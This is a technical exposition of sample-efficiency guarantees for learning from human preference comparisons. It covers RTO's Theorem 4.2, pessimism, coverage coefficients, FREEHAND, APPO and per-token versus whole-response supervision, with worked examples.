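RTO has a practical version and an idealised one. The practical version takes log-ratio rewards from a DPO-trained policy and runs PPO on them. For the idealised version, Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one (Theorem 4.2). Their abstract's claim that RTO finds a near-optimal policy "sample-efficiently" is based on this theorem. The samples are human comparisons collected in advance, and the learner asks for no new labels.

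### The idealised algorithm

The proof rests on four assumptions:

- Each token's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^*$. The feature vector has norm at most $L$ and the unknown weight vector $\theta^*$ has norm at most $B$.
- Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the summed token rewards of two responses to the same prompt.
- The learner knows the transitions, as in ordinary text generation.
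- No response is longer than $H$ tokens.

The algorithm first estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, searching only among weight vectors with norm at most $B$. This is ordinary reward-model training with a linear model.

It then measures how much the data reveal about each feature. For comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the sum of the features over one response minus the sum over the other. Labels depend on the weights only through $z_i^\top\theta^*$, so a comparison is informative only about features that differ between its two responses. The algorithm collects these differences in a matrix,

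$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top,$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The uncertainty about a token is then $\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$. If a token has a single feature of size 1, and that feature alone has differed by 1 in $m$ comparisons, the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{m+\lambda}$.

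Next comes pessimism. The algorithm lowers each token's estimated reward in proportion to its uncertainty:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\hat\theta - \varrho\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Finally, it computes the exact best policy for $\hat r$ with the usual $\beta$ penalty. This step uses no data, but no computer could carry it out, because the value of a token depends on every possible continuation.

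For the question about Australia's capital, let the first feature be 1 on the word "Canberra" and the second be 1 on the end marker, and let each be 0 on all other tokens. The Canberra response has summed features $(1,1)$ and the Sydney response has $(0,1)$, so $z=(1,0)$ in every comparison. After $n$ comparisons, $\Sigma$ has $n+\lambda$ in the entry for "Canberra" and only $\lambda$ in the entry for the end marker.

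### The bound and its proof

Theorem 4.2 states that, with high probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$2\varrho\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t \|\phi(s_t,a_t)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\Big] \;-\; \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first part is a coverage term, which adds up the uncertainty of every token in a response the best policy would write. The second part can only lower the bound.

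The proof uses the fact that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated weights, $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma$, is at most $\varrho$. When this holds, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the error in any token's estimated reward is at most $\varrho\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. The algorithm subtracts exactly this amount, so $\hat r$ never exceeds the true reward.

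Write $V(\pi;r)$ for the expected total of reward $r$ under policy $\pi$, net of the penalty. The shortfall splits into three differences:

$$\underbrace{V(\pi^*;r)-V(\pi^*;\hat r)}_{\text{undervaluing the best policy}} + \underbrace{V(\pi^*;\hat r)-V(\hat\pi;\hat r)}_{\text{planning}} + \underbrace{V(\hat\pi;\hat r)-V(\hat\pi;r)}_{\text{overvaluing the learned policy}}.$$

The reward $\hat r$ undervalues the best policy by at most twice the subtracted amount on each of its tokens, once for the estimation error and once for the subtraction. This gives the coverage term. The planning difference is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$, and a short calculation shows that it equals the KL part of the bound. The overvaluation is never positive either, because $\hat r$ never exceeds $r$.

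This last step relies on pessimism. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), whose analysis RTO builds on, proves that a learner can fail without it. In the paper's example, which has four possible responses, the policy that maximizes the reward estimated by maximum likelihood has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons are used. A pessimistic policy's loss on the same problem shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

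### How fast the error falls

Each comparison adds a term to $\Sigma$. If new pairs keep differing in the features that the best policy's tokens use, $\Sigma$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the uncertainty in those tokens' rewards falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in their setting, which has no penalty for leaving the reference policy.

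The penalty makes faster rates possible. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, whereas a $1/\sqrt n$ rate requires a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. They treat the whole response as one action and assume that the data cover what the best policy would write. The penalised objective is smooth around its best policy, so a small reward error with standard deviation $e$ lowers the objective by only about $e^2/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.02 lowers it by about 0.002, and halving the error cuts that loss to a quarter. The bound in Theorem 4.2 is linear in the error rather than quadratic, so it does not give the faster rate.

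Wu and colleagues also don't need pessimism. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any such reward gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability, so it can't put all its weight on one overrated response. But at $\beta=0.1$ the upper limit is about 22,000 times the reference probability, so a small penalty protects only weakly.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives a still faster rate for a fixed class of reward models and data drawn from the reference policy. The expected regret falls exponentially with the number of samples. But this rate applies to "temperature-zero" regret, which depends only on the top-scoring response and is therefore zero once the estimated reward ranks the best response first.

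### A factor that grows exponentially

Zhong and colleagues write the coefficient $\varrho$ as $\tilde{O}(\sqrt d)$, a notation that usually hides constants and logarithms. Their appendix gives the full expression:

$$\varrho = C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{\Upsilon}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \frac1\Upsilon = 2+e^{2HLB}+e^{-2HLB},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. For all but small rewards, $\varrho$ is therefore roughly proportional to $e^{HLB}$. If $HLB=5$, this factor multiplies the error bound by about 148. Since the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, the number of comparisons needed to reach a given bound grows by the square of that, about 22,000.

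With a length limit of 500 tokens, $HLB=5$ when $LB$, the largest possible reward for one token, is 0.01. Doubling the limit to 1,000 tokens, with nothing else changed, raises the factor from 22,000 to about 490 million.

The factor comes from comparisons whose outcome is nearly certain. With $HLB=5$, total rewards lie between −5 and 5, so two responses can differ by 10. Labellers would then choose the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons. Until someone does, a difference of 10 is hard to tell from one of 12. The information in a comparison about the difference in total reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a labeller prefers the first response. This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.000045 for a difference of 10. The proof has to allow for every comparison being this uninformative.

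Most real comparisons are much closer. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, this would mean that each labeller chose the better response about 84% of the time, and that a comparison carried a little over half the information of an even split. For data like these, the exponential factor greatly overstates how many comparisons a good estimate requires.

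But $\varrho$ also sets the size of the subtraction, so an overly cautious value changes what the algorithm does. In the Canberra example, $H=6$ and $L=1$, so $HLB=5$ means $B=0.83$. Suppose the true weight on "Canberra" is 0.83, so labellers prefer the Canberra response 70% of the time. A thousand comparisons would estimate this weight to within about 0.14. Yet with $C=1$, $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\varrho$ is about 363, and after 10,000 comparisons the algorithm still subtracts 3.6 from the reward of "Canberra". It subtracts nothing from "Sydney", which has no features in this example, so it chooses the wrong answer until it has about 190,000 comparisons.

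Most of this caution is unnecessary, because $HLB$ allows every token to have the largest possible reward. The two responses in this example differ by only one word, and their total rewards can differ by at most 0.83. If the formula used 0.83 instead of $HLB$, about 41 comparisons would be enough to make "Canberra" the preferred answer.

Theorem 5.2 of Zhu and colleagues covers comparisons of whole trajectories, but its error bound contains the larger factor $1/\Upsilon$ where RTO's contains $1/\sqrt\Upsilon$. (Their printed formula for trajectories omits the growing exponential, apparently by mistake, since the proof of the single-step version includes it.) With $HLB=5$, the larger factor multiplies the error bound by about 22,000 and the data requirement by about 490 million. Zhong and colleagues state RTO's smaller factor without proof, calling it standard, and large-sample theory supports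 it. A nearly certain comparison carries little information, but its label is also less noisy, which partly compensates. Zhu and colleagues' proof applies the same noise bound to every label, so it doesn't account for this.

Some methods that collect comparisons during training avoid the exponential dependence by optimising a different objective, according to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

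### Features that cancel

The coverage term would be a problem even if $\varrho$ were accurate, because $\Sigma$ records differences between responses while the term measures the features of single tokens. A feature equally present in both responses of every pair cancels from every $z_i$, so its entry in $\Sigma$ stays at $\lambda$ and its uncertainty never shrinks.

The end marker is such a feature, because every complete response has exactly one. The table shows the uncertainty of each token in the Canberra response with $\lambda=1$. Words without features contribute nothing. The last column gives the uncertainty of the whole response after subtracting the features of the Sydney response.

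| Comparisons | "Canberra" | End marker | Sum, as in Theorem 4.2 | Whole response, relative to Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 1 | 1.100 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1 | 1.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.001 | 0.001 |

A larger $\lambda$ would reduce the end marker's uncertainty but raise $\varrho$, and the product of the two never drops below $CB$. The bound on the policy's loss therefore stays above a fixed amount, no matter how many labels people provide.

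In this case only the bound gets worse. Every response contains one end marker, so the algorithm subtracts the same amount from all of them and their ranking doesn't change. Other features can also change the policy. Suppose one feature is 1 on every token and labellers only compare responses of equal length. The feature cancels in every comparison, so the algorithm keeps subtracting a fixed amount for each token, however many comparisons there are. This favours short responses, though the data contain no evidence that labellers prefer them.

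Zhu and colleagues address the problem by subtracting a reference vector $v$ from the features before measuring uncertainty. In their example, two actions have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so the first feature cancels, and the uncertainty of the first action becomes arbitrarily large as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Subtracting $v=(1,0)$ keeps that uncertainty to at most 1. Subtracting the same vector from every action's features doesn't change which action is best. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting $v$ to the feature vector that appears most often in the data.

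This works for RTO only if the algorithm measures the uncertainty of the whole response instead of adding the uncertainties of its tokens. For example, spreading the reference vector $(0,1)$ evenly over the six tokens of the Canberra response would subtract one sixth of an end marker from each. The words before the end marker would then have uncertainty too. As data accumulate, the sum would approach 1.67, which is worse than the original limit of 1.

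An appendix to the RTO paper contains a more suitable version. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over all plausible weights, and its bound is

$$2\varrho\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Zhong and colleagues subtract no reference vector here either, so the end marker still contributes 1. Subtracting a reference vector from the expected sum, in both the algorithm and the bound, solves the problem, and the proof needs no other change. But this makes planning harder. The subtraction depends on everything the policy writes on average, so the algorithm can't calculate it for each token in advance.

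### No comparison with whole-response learning

Zhong and colleagues do not compare the number of labels in Theorem 4.2 with the number needed to learn a reward for whole responses. The comparison is easy with linear rewards because a model of total rewards can use the same $d$ weights, so the likelihood, the estimate $\hat\theta$ and the matrix $\Sigma$ would be the same.

The whole-response analysis gives a coverage term that is never larger than the token-by-token one, because the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. Suppose a response has 500 tokens, each with an uncertainty of 0.01, and their features are unrelated to one another. The token-by-token term is then 5, while the whole-response term is about 0.22. Reducing the first to the level of the second would take 500 times as many comparisons.

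Theorem 4.2 therefore shows that, under its assumptions, a fixed set of comparisons can be enough to learn a good policy, but it does not show that per-token rewards reduce the number of comparisons needed. The paper's Proposition 3.2 compares per-token rewards with whole-response rewards, but for a learner that receives the true rewards as feedback instead of inferring them from comparisons.

### Guarantees beyond linear rewards

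Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow any class of reward models, including neural networks, not just linear ones. The reward can be a score for the whole response, with no division into steps. They still assume realisability and total rewards between 0 and some $r_{\max}$.

The FREEHAND algorithm finds the reward model that best fits the labels and keeps every other model that fits almost as well. Under each of these models, it subtracts the average reward of a reference set of responses from a policy's reward. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case result across the models. The subtraction is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. If the reference responses come from the data, the end marker's reward cancels, as it should.

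With high probability, the learned policy falls short of any chosen target policy by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,K^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class of reward models. With $d$ linear features, $\log\mathcal N$ is roughly proportional to $d$. The coverage coefficient $K$ is the largest ratio of two errors over all candidate reward models. The numerator is the model's average error in the difference in reward between the target policy's responses and the reference responses. The denominator is its root-mean-square error on the pairs that labellers compared. $K$ is therefore small if any model that is accurate on the data is also accurate about the target policy.

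If the target policy is the one that generated the reference responses, $K$ is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as that policy. RTO's bound has no corresponding guarantee.

The factor $\kappa$ corresponds to $1/\Upsilon$. For the Bradley–Terry model it is $2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}$, and the data requirement grows with $\kappa^2$. Using the total range $r_{\max}$, instead of multiplying a per-token limit by the length, can greatly reduce this requirement. If total rewards span a range of 4, $\kappa^2$ is about 3,200 for responses of any length. If they span 10, as in Zhu and colleagues' analysis with $HLB=5$, it is about 490 million.

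Zhan and colleagues also extend the result to unknown transitions, which adds a second error term for the transition model. This extension could matter for a language model that calls a search engine, because the text it returns is unpredictable. They prove separately that, in general, the data must cover whole trajectories and not just each step.

The FREEHAND paper acknowledges that its planning step is computationally hard. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) replaces this step with a game. Its algorithm, APPO, alternates between two updates. The first changes the reward function to lower the current policy's reward relative to that of the policy that collected the data, with a penalty for departing from the reward differences that the fitted model predicts between pairs of trajectories. The second improves the policy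 under this unfavourable reward. This makes APPO pessimistic without requiring a list of plausible reward models, and standard neural network training can carry out both updates approximately.

Kang and Oh count two kinds of data. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, APPO needs a number of labelled comparisons proportional to

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{TR}}^2\,\kappa^2\,H\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

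where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions for one step, and $C_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the best policy and under the data-collecting policy. The dependence on labels matches FREEHAND's. But the number of unlabelled trajectory pairs grows as $H^5/\varepsilon^4$, where FREEHAND with unknown transitions needs $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the error thus takes 4 times as many labels and 16 times as many unlabelled pairs. That is a reasonable trade where labels are expensive and trajectories are cheap, although $H^5$ is about $3\times10^{13}$ for 500 tokens.

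The ratio $C_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is a more serious obstacle for text. If the best policy gives each token of some response only 2% more probability than the data-collecting policy does, the ratio for 500 tokens is about 20,000. The number of labels depends on the square of this ratio. $K$ can be much smaller, because it depends on which errors the class of reward models can make. Kang and Oh note that their proof also works with a coefficient like $K$.

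The experiments tested a practical version of APPO on simulated robot tasks, not on language. A program used the true reward to label 500 or 1,000 pairs of 25-step segments. Across eight tasks and both amounts of data, APPO had an average rank of 2.1 among five methods, slightly better than the 2.3 of a standard method that trains on a learned per-step reward. Results on single tasks varied widely. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, where the standard method almost always failed, but only 27% of the time at a sweeping task, where the standard method reached 87%.

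### What practical RTO leaves out

The practical version of RTO keeps the outline of the proved algorithm, which is to learn token rewards from comparisons and then optimise them. It drops or changes most of what the proof uses:

- **Linear rewards.** The token rewards are log-ratios from a neural network trained with DPO. There are no fixed features, so the theorem's $\Sigma$, $L$ and $B$ have no counterpart, and nothing ensures that the network can represent the true reward.
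- **Pessimism.** The algorithm subtracts nothing for uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues regard a penalty for leaving the reference policy as a practical substitute, and the result of Wu and colleagues suggests that pessimism may be unnecessary with such a penalty. But their proof requires the exact best policy for a reward fitted by maximum likelihood, which practical RTO does not compute.
- **Exact planning.** PPO only approximates the best policy, and the published runs make a single pass over the prompts. Zhong and colleagues note that an inexact policy adds an error term to the bound. They refer to existing analyses of PPO-like algorithms for that term but do not work it out for RTO.
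- **A single estimate of the reward.** The practical version mixes log-ratio rewards with the score of a separate reward model, so its objective is not the one in the theorem.
- **A count of comparisons alone.** The proved algorithm generates no responses, because it can work out the best policy from the reward by calculation. Practical RTO needs a fresh response for every training prompt, and Theorem 4.2 puts no limit on how many.

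## Whether feedback on every token needs fewer samples

Theorem 4.2 leaves open whether per-token rewards reduce the amount of data needed. Two other results address this question and seem at first to conflict. Zhong and colleagues prove that a learner searching for the best response needs exponentially fewer queries if it receives a score for each token. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a learner that sees only total rewards needs at most polynomially more data than one that sees the reward of every step.

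### Searching with a score for each token

Proposition 3.2 of Zhong and colleagues concerns a single prompt. An ideal policy $\pi^*$ (they suggest GPT-4) assigns every response a probability, and the learner tries to find the most likely one. The vocabulary has $A$ tokens and every response has $H$ tokens. For each response the learner submits, response-level feedback gives it $\log\pi^*(y\mid x)$, while token-level feedback gives it $\log\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ for every token. The token-level scores add up to the response-level score. Each sample is a scored response, not a human comparison.

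The proposition also assumes that the ideal policy gives some response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, so a small $\xi$ means that the policy strongly favours one response. It then states that the search takes $A^H$ queries with response-level scores and at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ with token-level scores.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with $A=2$, $H=3$ and $\xi=1$, so there are eight responses and one has probability at least one half. The table shows an unlucky search in one such example, where the best response is $aaa$.

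| Query | Probability of the first one, two and three tokens | Responses ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| $baa$ | 1/8, then no higher | All four that start with $b$ |
| $aba$ | 7/8, 1/8, then no higher | $aba$ and $abb$ |
| $aab$ | 7/8, 3/4, 1/4 | $aab$ |
| $aaa$ | 7/8, 3/4, 1/2 | None: this is the best response |

The first query shows that any response starting with $b$ has a probability of at most 1/8. The best response has a probability of at least 1/2, so this query rules out all four responses that start with $b$. Four queries are enough to find the best response. With response-level scores, the first query would have ruled out only $baa$, and the proposition's count includes all eight responses.

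The general proof works the same way. Call a prefix of a response *heavy* if its probability is at least $A^{-\xi}$. Every prefix of the best response is heavy, so the learner can discard all continuations of any prefix that is not heavy. Each new query either finds a prefix whose continuations can be discarded or completes a heavy response. The number of queries is therefore at most the number of such prefixes plus the number of complete heavy responses.

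Zhong and colleagues put this number at $A^{\xi+1}$, which is too low. Probabilities sum to one, so there are at most $A^\xi$ heavy beginnings of any given length, and each has $A$ possible next tokens. That gives up to $A^{\xi+1}$ end points at each length, and up to $H A^{\xi+1}$ in total. The error doesn't show in the example because it has exactly four end points. With two tokens, $\xi=1$ and ten-token responses, an unlucky learner can guess wrong at a new position in every query and need ten queries, more than the four the proposition allows. The gap is still exponential after the correction, since response-level scores could require about a thousand queries.

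Even the smaller count is large for a real language model. If the ideal policy gives each token of its most likely 500-token response a probability of 0.9, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, then $\xi$ is about 4.9. This is far below $H$, as Zhong and colleagues expect, but $A^{\xi+1}$ is still more than $10^{27}$.

### Why the token scores are so informative

The probability of a first token is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that start with it. In the example, the score for a first $b$ therefore carries information about four responses, including three the learner has not submitted, which is why one query can rule out so much.

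If each response's last token carried the whole score and every earlier token scored zero, token-level feedback would contain the same information as response-level feedback, and the search would again take up to eight queries. The proposition compares totals with one especially informative per-token reward, so its result doesn't hold for token-level feedback in general.

Human comparisons provide only noisy labels about differences between responses' total rewards, not this per-token reward. The total rewards of all $A^H$ responses would determine the ideal policy's probability for every token, but a learner who knew them all would already know the best response. A DPO-trained policy provides estimates of these probabilities, and their accuracy depends on how many comparisons it was trained on. The sample count in Proposition 3.2 does not include those comparisons.

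The $A^H$ figure also assumes that the scores of some responses can't be used to predict the scores of others. But if rewards are linear, as in Theorem 4.2, with 100 features, then exact total scores for 100 suitably different responses would determine every weight, however long the responses are.

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, similarly count the samples needed to choose a single next token. They train a small model on the log-ratio rewards of a larger teacher trained with DPO. They argue that finding the best token at position $t$ of a $T$-token response takes a constant number of samples with the teacher's log-ratios, about $A$ samples with a reward for each token, and about $A^{T-t}$ with a reward only at the end. The first number is constant because the teacher has already learned from comparisons,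 and the count leaves those comparisons out. The second is correct only if the token with the highest immediate reward is also the best choice overall. In the earlier two-token example, one of the reward functions that fitted every label gave the wrong first token the highest immediate reward.

### Learning step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues consider a fixed dataset of trajectories generated by one policy. The learner sees the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total, which lies between 0 and 1, under outcome supervision. The learner must judge policies that behave differently from the one that generated the data, so the result depends on the data's coverage of their behavior.

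There are two ways to measure it. Let $d_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and chooses action $a$. For a target policy $\pi$ and a data-collecting policy $\mu$, the per-step and per-response coverage coefficients are

$$C_{\text{step}} = \max_{t,s,a}\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_t^{\mu}(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{resp}} = \max_{y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

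A larger coefficient means worse coverage. $C_{\text{resp}}$ is the trajectory ratio in Kang and Oh's bound, applied to text. $C_{\text{step}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{resp}}$, because it pools all the trajectories that pass through the same state and action.

The per-response coefficient can be much larger than the per-step one. Suppose responses have 20 tokens, each either $a$ or $b$. The data-collecting policy picks each token with probability 1/2, and the target policy always writes $a$. If the state records only the position and the last token, the data-collecting policy is in state "$a$" and chooses $a$ with probability 1/4, while the target policy does so with probability 1, so the per-step coefficient is 4. The data-collecting policy writes twenty $a$'s in a row with probability $2^{-20}$, so the per-response coefficient is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

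The learner fits a reward for each step by least squares, so that the fitted rewards in each trajectory add up to the observed total as closely as possible. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total of policy $\pi$, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected total under the fitted reward, $n$ the number of trajectories and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions, one of which is the true reward. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

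$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The amount of data needed grows with $H^3 C_{\text{step}}$, while a simpler argument gives $C_{\text{resp}}$. In the example these numbers are 32,000 and about a million. For responses of up to 13 tokens the simpler argument would give the better bound, if the hidden constants are similar.

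The learner can then label a second batch of trajectories with the fitted rewards and run any algorithm that needs a reward at every step. Jia and colleagues note that even with true step rewards, the hardest problems need data in proportion to $C_{\text{step}}/\varepsilon^2$. Seeing only totals therefore increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in $H$. The basic result requires good coverage of every policy the learner might choose, but with pessimism it requires coverage of only the best policy.

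Theorem 4 extends the result to human comparisons. The learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood, and $n$ now counts labelled pairs of trajectories. For any two policies, the average error in the difference between their total rewards has the same $H^{3/2}$ factor and the same dependence on $n$. The larger of the two policies' per-step coefficients replaces $C_{\text{step}}$, and there is also a factor exponential in the reward range, as in other proofs about comparisons.

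### Why errors that cancel in the data cancel elsewhere

The fitted step rewards may be quite wrong. One step could be too high by 0.5 and the next too low by 0.5, and every total in the data would still fit. The danger is that a new policy might take the first of these steps without the second. Jia and colleagues rule this out with what they call the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. If $f$ is the error in the fitted reward of a step and $f(\tau)$ is its sum over a trajectory $\tau$, then, up to logarithmic factors,

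$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \;\lesssim\; H^3\,C_{\text{step}}\;\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

The proof relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends on the current state and not on how the policy got there. In the 20-token example, take all the responses whose tenth token is $a$. The tokens before and after that point vary independently of each other, so

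$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(\tau)\mid s\big) = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(\text{before})\mid s\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(\text{after})\mid s\big).$$

If the error in the first half varied a lot, the second half couldn't compensate for it each time, because it has no record of the first half. The total error is small throughout the data, so the error before each commonly visited state must be close to some fixed number $\Phi(s)$. Adding one more step changes this number from $\Phi(s)$ to $\Phi(s')$, which means that

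$$f(s,a)\approx\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The fitted reward is therefore close to the true reward plus potential-based shaping terms. The learner has not found the true step rewards, but the shaping terms cancel along any trajectory whose steps all appear in the data, even if the whole trajectory does not.

At some states, however, the error before the state varies widely. These states must be rare in the data, or the totals would not fit. If the data-collecting policy visits them with probability $p$ at some step, the target policy visits them with probability at most $C_{\text{step}}\,p$. The proof uses coverage only for this bound, one step at a time, so it never multiplies the ratios over the whole trajectory.

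### When the state is the whole text

In the token-level decision process, the last state and action together make up the whole response, so $C_{\text{step}}$ equals $C_{\text{resp}}$. Both are $2^{20}$ in the 20-token example. Jia and colleagues say this when they discuss DPO, and they suggest robotics as a setting where their bounds are much tighter than earlier ones.

The lemma also no longer helps, because each state now has exactly one history. The state therefore determines the error before it, and the independence of the two halves adds nothing. Theorem 1 is still true, but the definition of $C_{\text{resp}}$ directly gives the same bound without the factor of $H^{3/2}$.

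The broader claim that step rewards save little data in the worst case still holds for text, but for a much simpler reason. The true reward may all fall on the last token, in which case step labels give no information beyond the total. An analysis of unrestricted per-token rewards has to allow for this case, so it can't guarantee that step rewards reduce the data needed.

A smaller state could bring back the per-step advantage only if it summarised the text well enough to determine the reward of the next token. The policy that wrote the data and the policies the learner considers would also have to base their choices on the summary alone. Ordinary language models don't meet this requirement exactly, because they condition on everything they have written.

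Restricting the reward model is a more promising way to avoid needing a million responses. Suppose the total reward in the example depends only on the number of $a$'s, with one unknown weight. A response with twenty $a$'s has 10 more than average, and the difference between two random responses has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$. The coefficient $K$ in the FREEHAND bound is then $10/\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and the number of comparisons grows with $K^2=10$. The same restriction works equally well for a model that scores only whole responses.

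### A lower bound that seems to disagree

Zhan and colleagues, who proposed FREEHAND, also prove that good per-step coverage is not enough for learning from comparisons (their Theorem 2). For any $C>1$ and trajectories of at least two steps, there are problems with $C_{\text{step}}\le C$ in which every learner falls short of the best policy by at least a constant times $\min(C-1,1)$, no matter how many comparisons it has. The result holds even when the true reward is a sum of step rewards, as Jia and colleagues assume.

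The proof uses a process with a single state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. Only the last two steps matter, so we can treat it as a two-step problem. Half the trajectories in the data are $ab$ and half are $ba$. The first candidate reward gives 1 for each $a$ and 0 for each $b$, and the second swaps these values.

| Trajectory | Share of the data | Total if $a$ earns 1 | Total if $b$ earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
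| $aa$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $ab$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $ba$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $bb$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every trajectory in the data has a total of 1 under both rewards, so each label is equally likely to go either way, and the labels can't distinguish the two rewards. The best policy writes $aa$ under one reward and $bb$ under the other. Any policy's expected totals under the two rewards add up to 2, while the best possible totals add up to 4, so the learner falls short by at least 1 under at least one of the rewards. Per-step coverage is still good, with $C_{\text{step}} = 2$ for either best policy, because each action appears half the time at each step. But $C_{\text{resp}}$ is infinite, since neither $aa$ nor $bb$ ever appears in the data.

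In this example, the reward is realisable, it is a sum over steps, and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, as Theorem 4 of Jia and colleagues requires. Jia and colleagues also require the data to come from a Markov policy, whose choice depends only on the current state. With one state, such a policy chooses its two actions independently, so if it picks $a$ half the time at each step, it produces $aa$ a quarter of the time. Comparisons with $aa$ would then quickly reveal which reward is correct. Zhan and colleagues instead allow any distribution over trajectories, including one in which the second action is always the opposite of the first.

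Such data could easily arise in practice, because preference datasets often combine responses from several models. If one policy always writes $ab$ and another always writes $ba$, each policy is Markov, but a dataset that pools their output is not.

The conflict disappears for text, where the state includes the first token. Choosing $a$ after $a$ is then a state-action pair that never appears in the data, so $C_{\text{step}}$ is also infinite and the theorem of Jia and colleagues gives no guarantee.

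Zhan and colleagues also prove that some dependence on $C_{\text{resp}}$ is unavoidable in general. For problems with $C_{\text{resp}}\le C$, the worst-case shortfall after $N$ comparisons is at least a constant times $\min\big(C-1,\sqrt{(C-1)/N}\big)$. For large $N$, this nearly matches FREEHAND's guarantee. To reach the same small shortfall, the hardest problems with a coefficient of a million therefore need about a million times as many comparisons as the hardest problems with a coefficient of 2.

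### Problems where step labels do save data

Polynomial factors can still add many samples. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds that match, up to logarithmic factors, for learning from one total score per trajectory. With step rewards between 0 and 1 and constant per-step coverage, the learner needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, a factor of $H$ more than if it observed the reward at each step.

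Scoring whole responses takes more samples than scoring each token, and much of the difference comes from noise. Suppose that at every step one of two tokens has an average reward $\Delta$ higher than the other, and that each response gets a score of either 0 or $H$, which is correct on average but has a standard deviation of about $H/2$. Learning which token is better at a given step then takes about $H^2/\Delta^2$ scored responses. With a separate 0-or-1 score for each step, it takes about $1/\Delta^2$. Choosing the worse token at many of the $H$ steps loses about $H\Delta$ in total reward, so reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ requires detecting differences of about $\varepsilon/H$. This makes the two counts $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ and $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. They differ by a factor of $H^2$, compared with a factor of $H$ between the hardest problems for each kind of feedback, though the gap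 would be smaller if the total score were less noisy.

Ren and Xie obtain the same dependence on $H$ and coverage for comparisons, up to constants that depend on the preference model.

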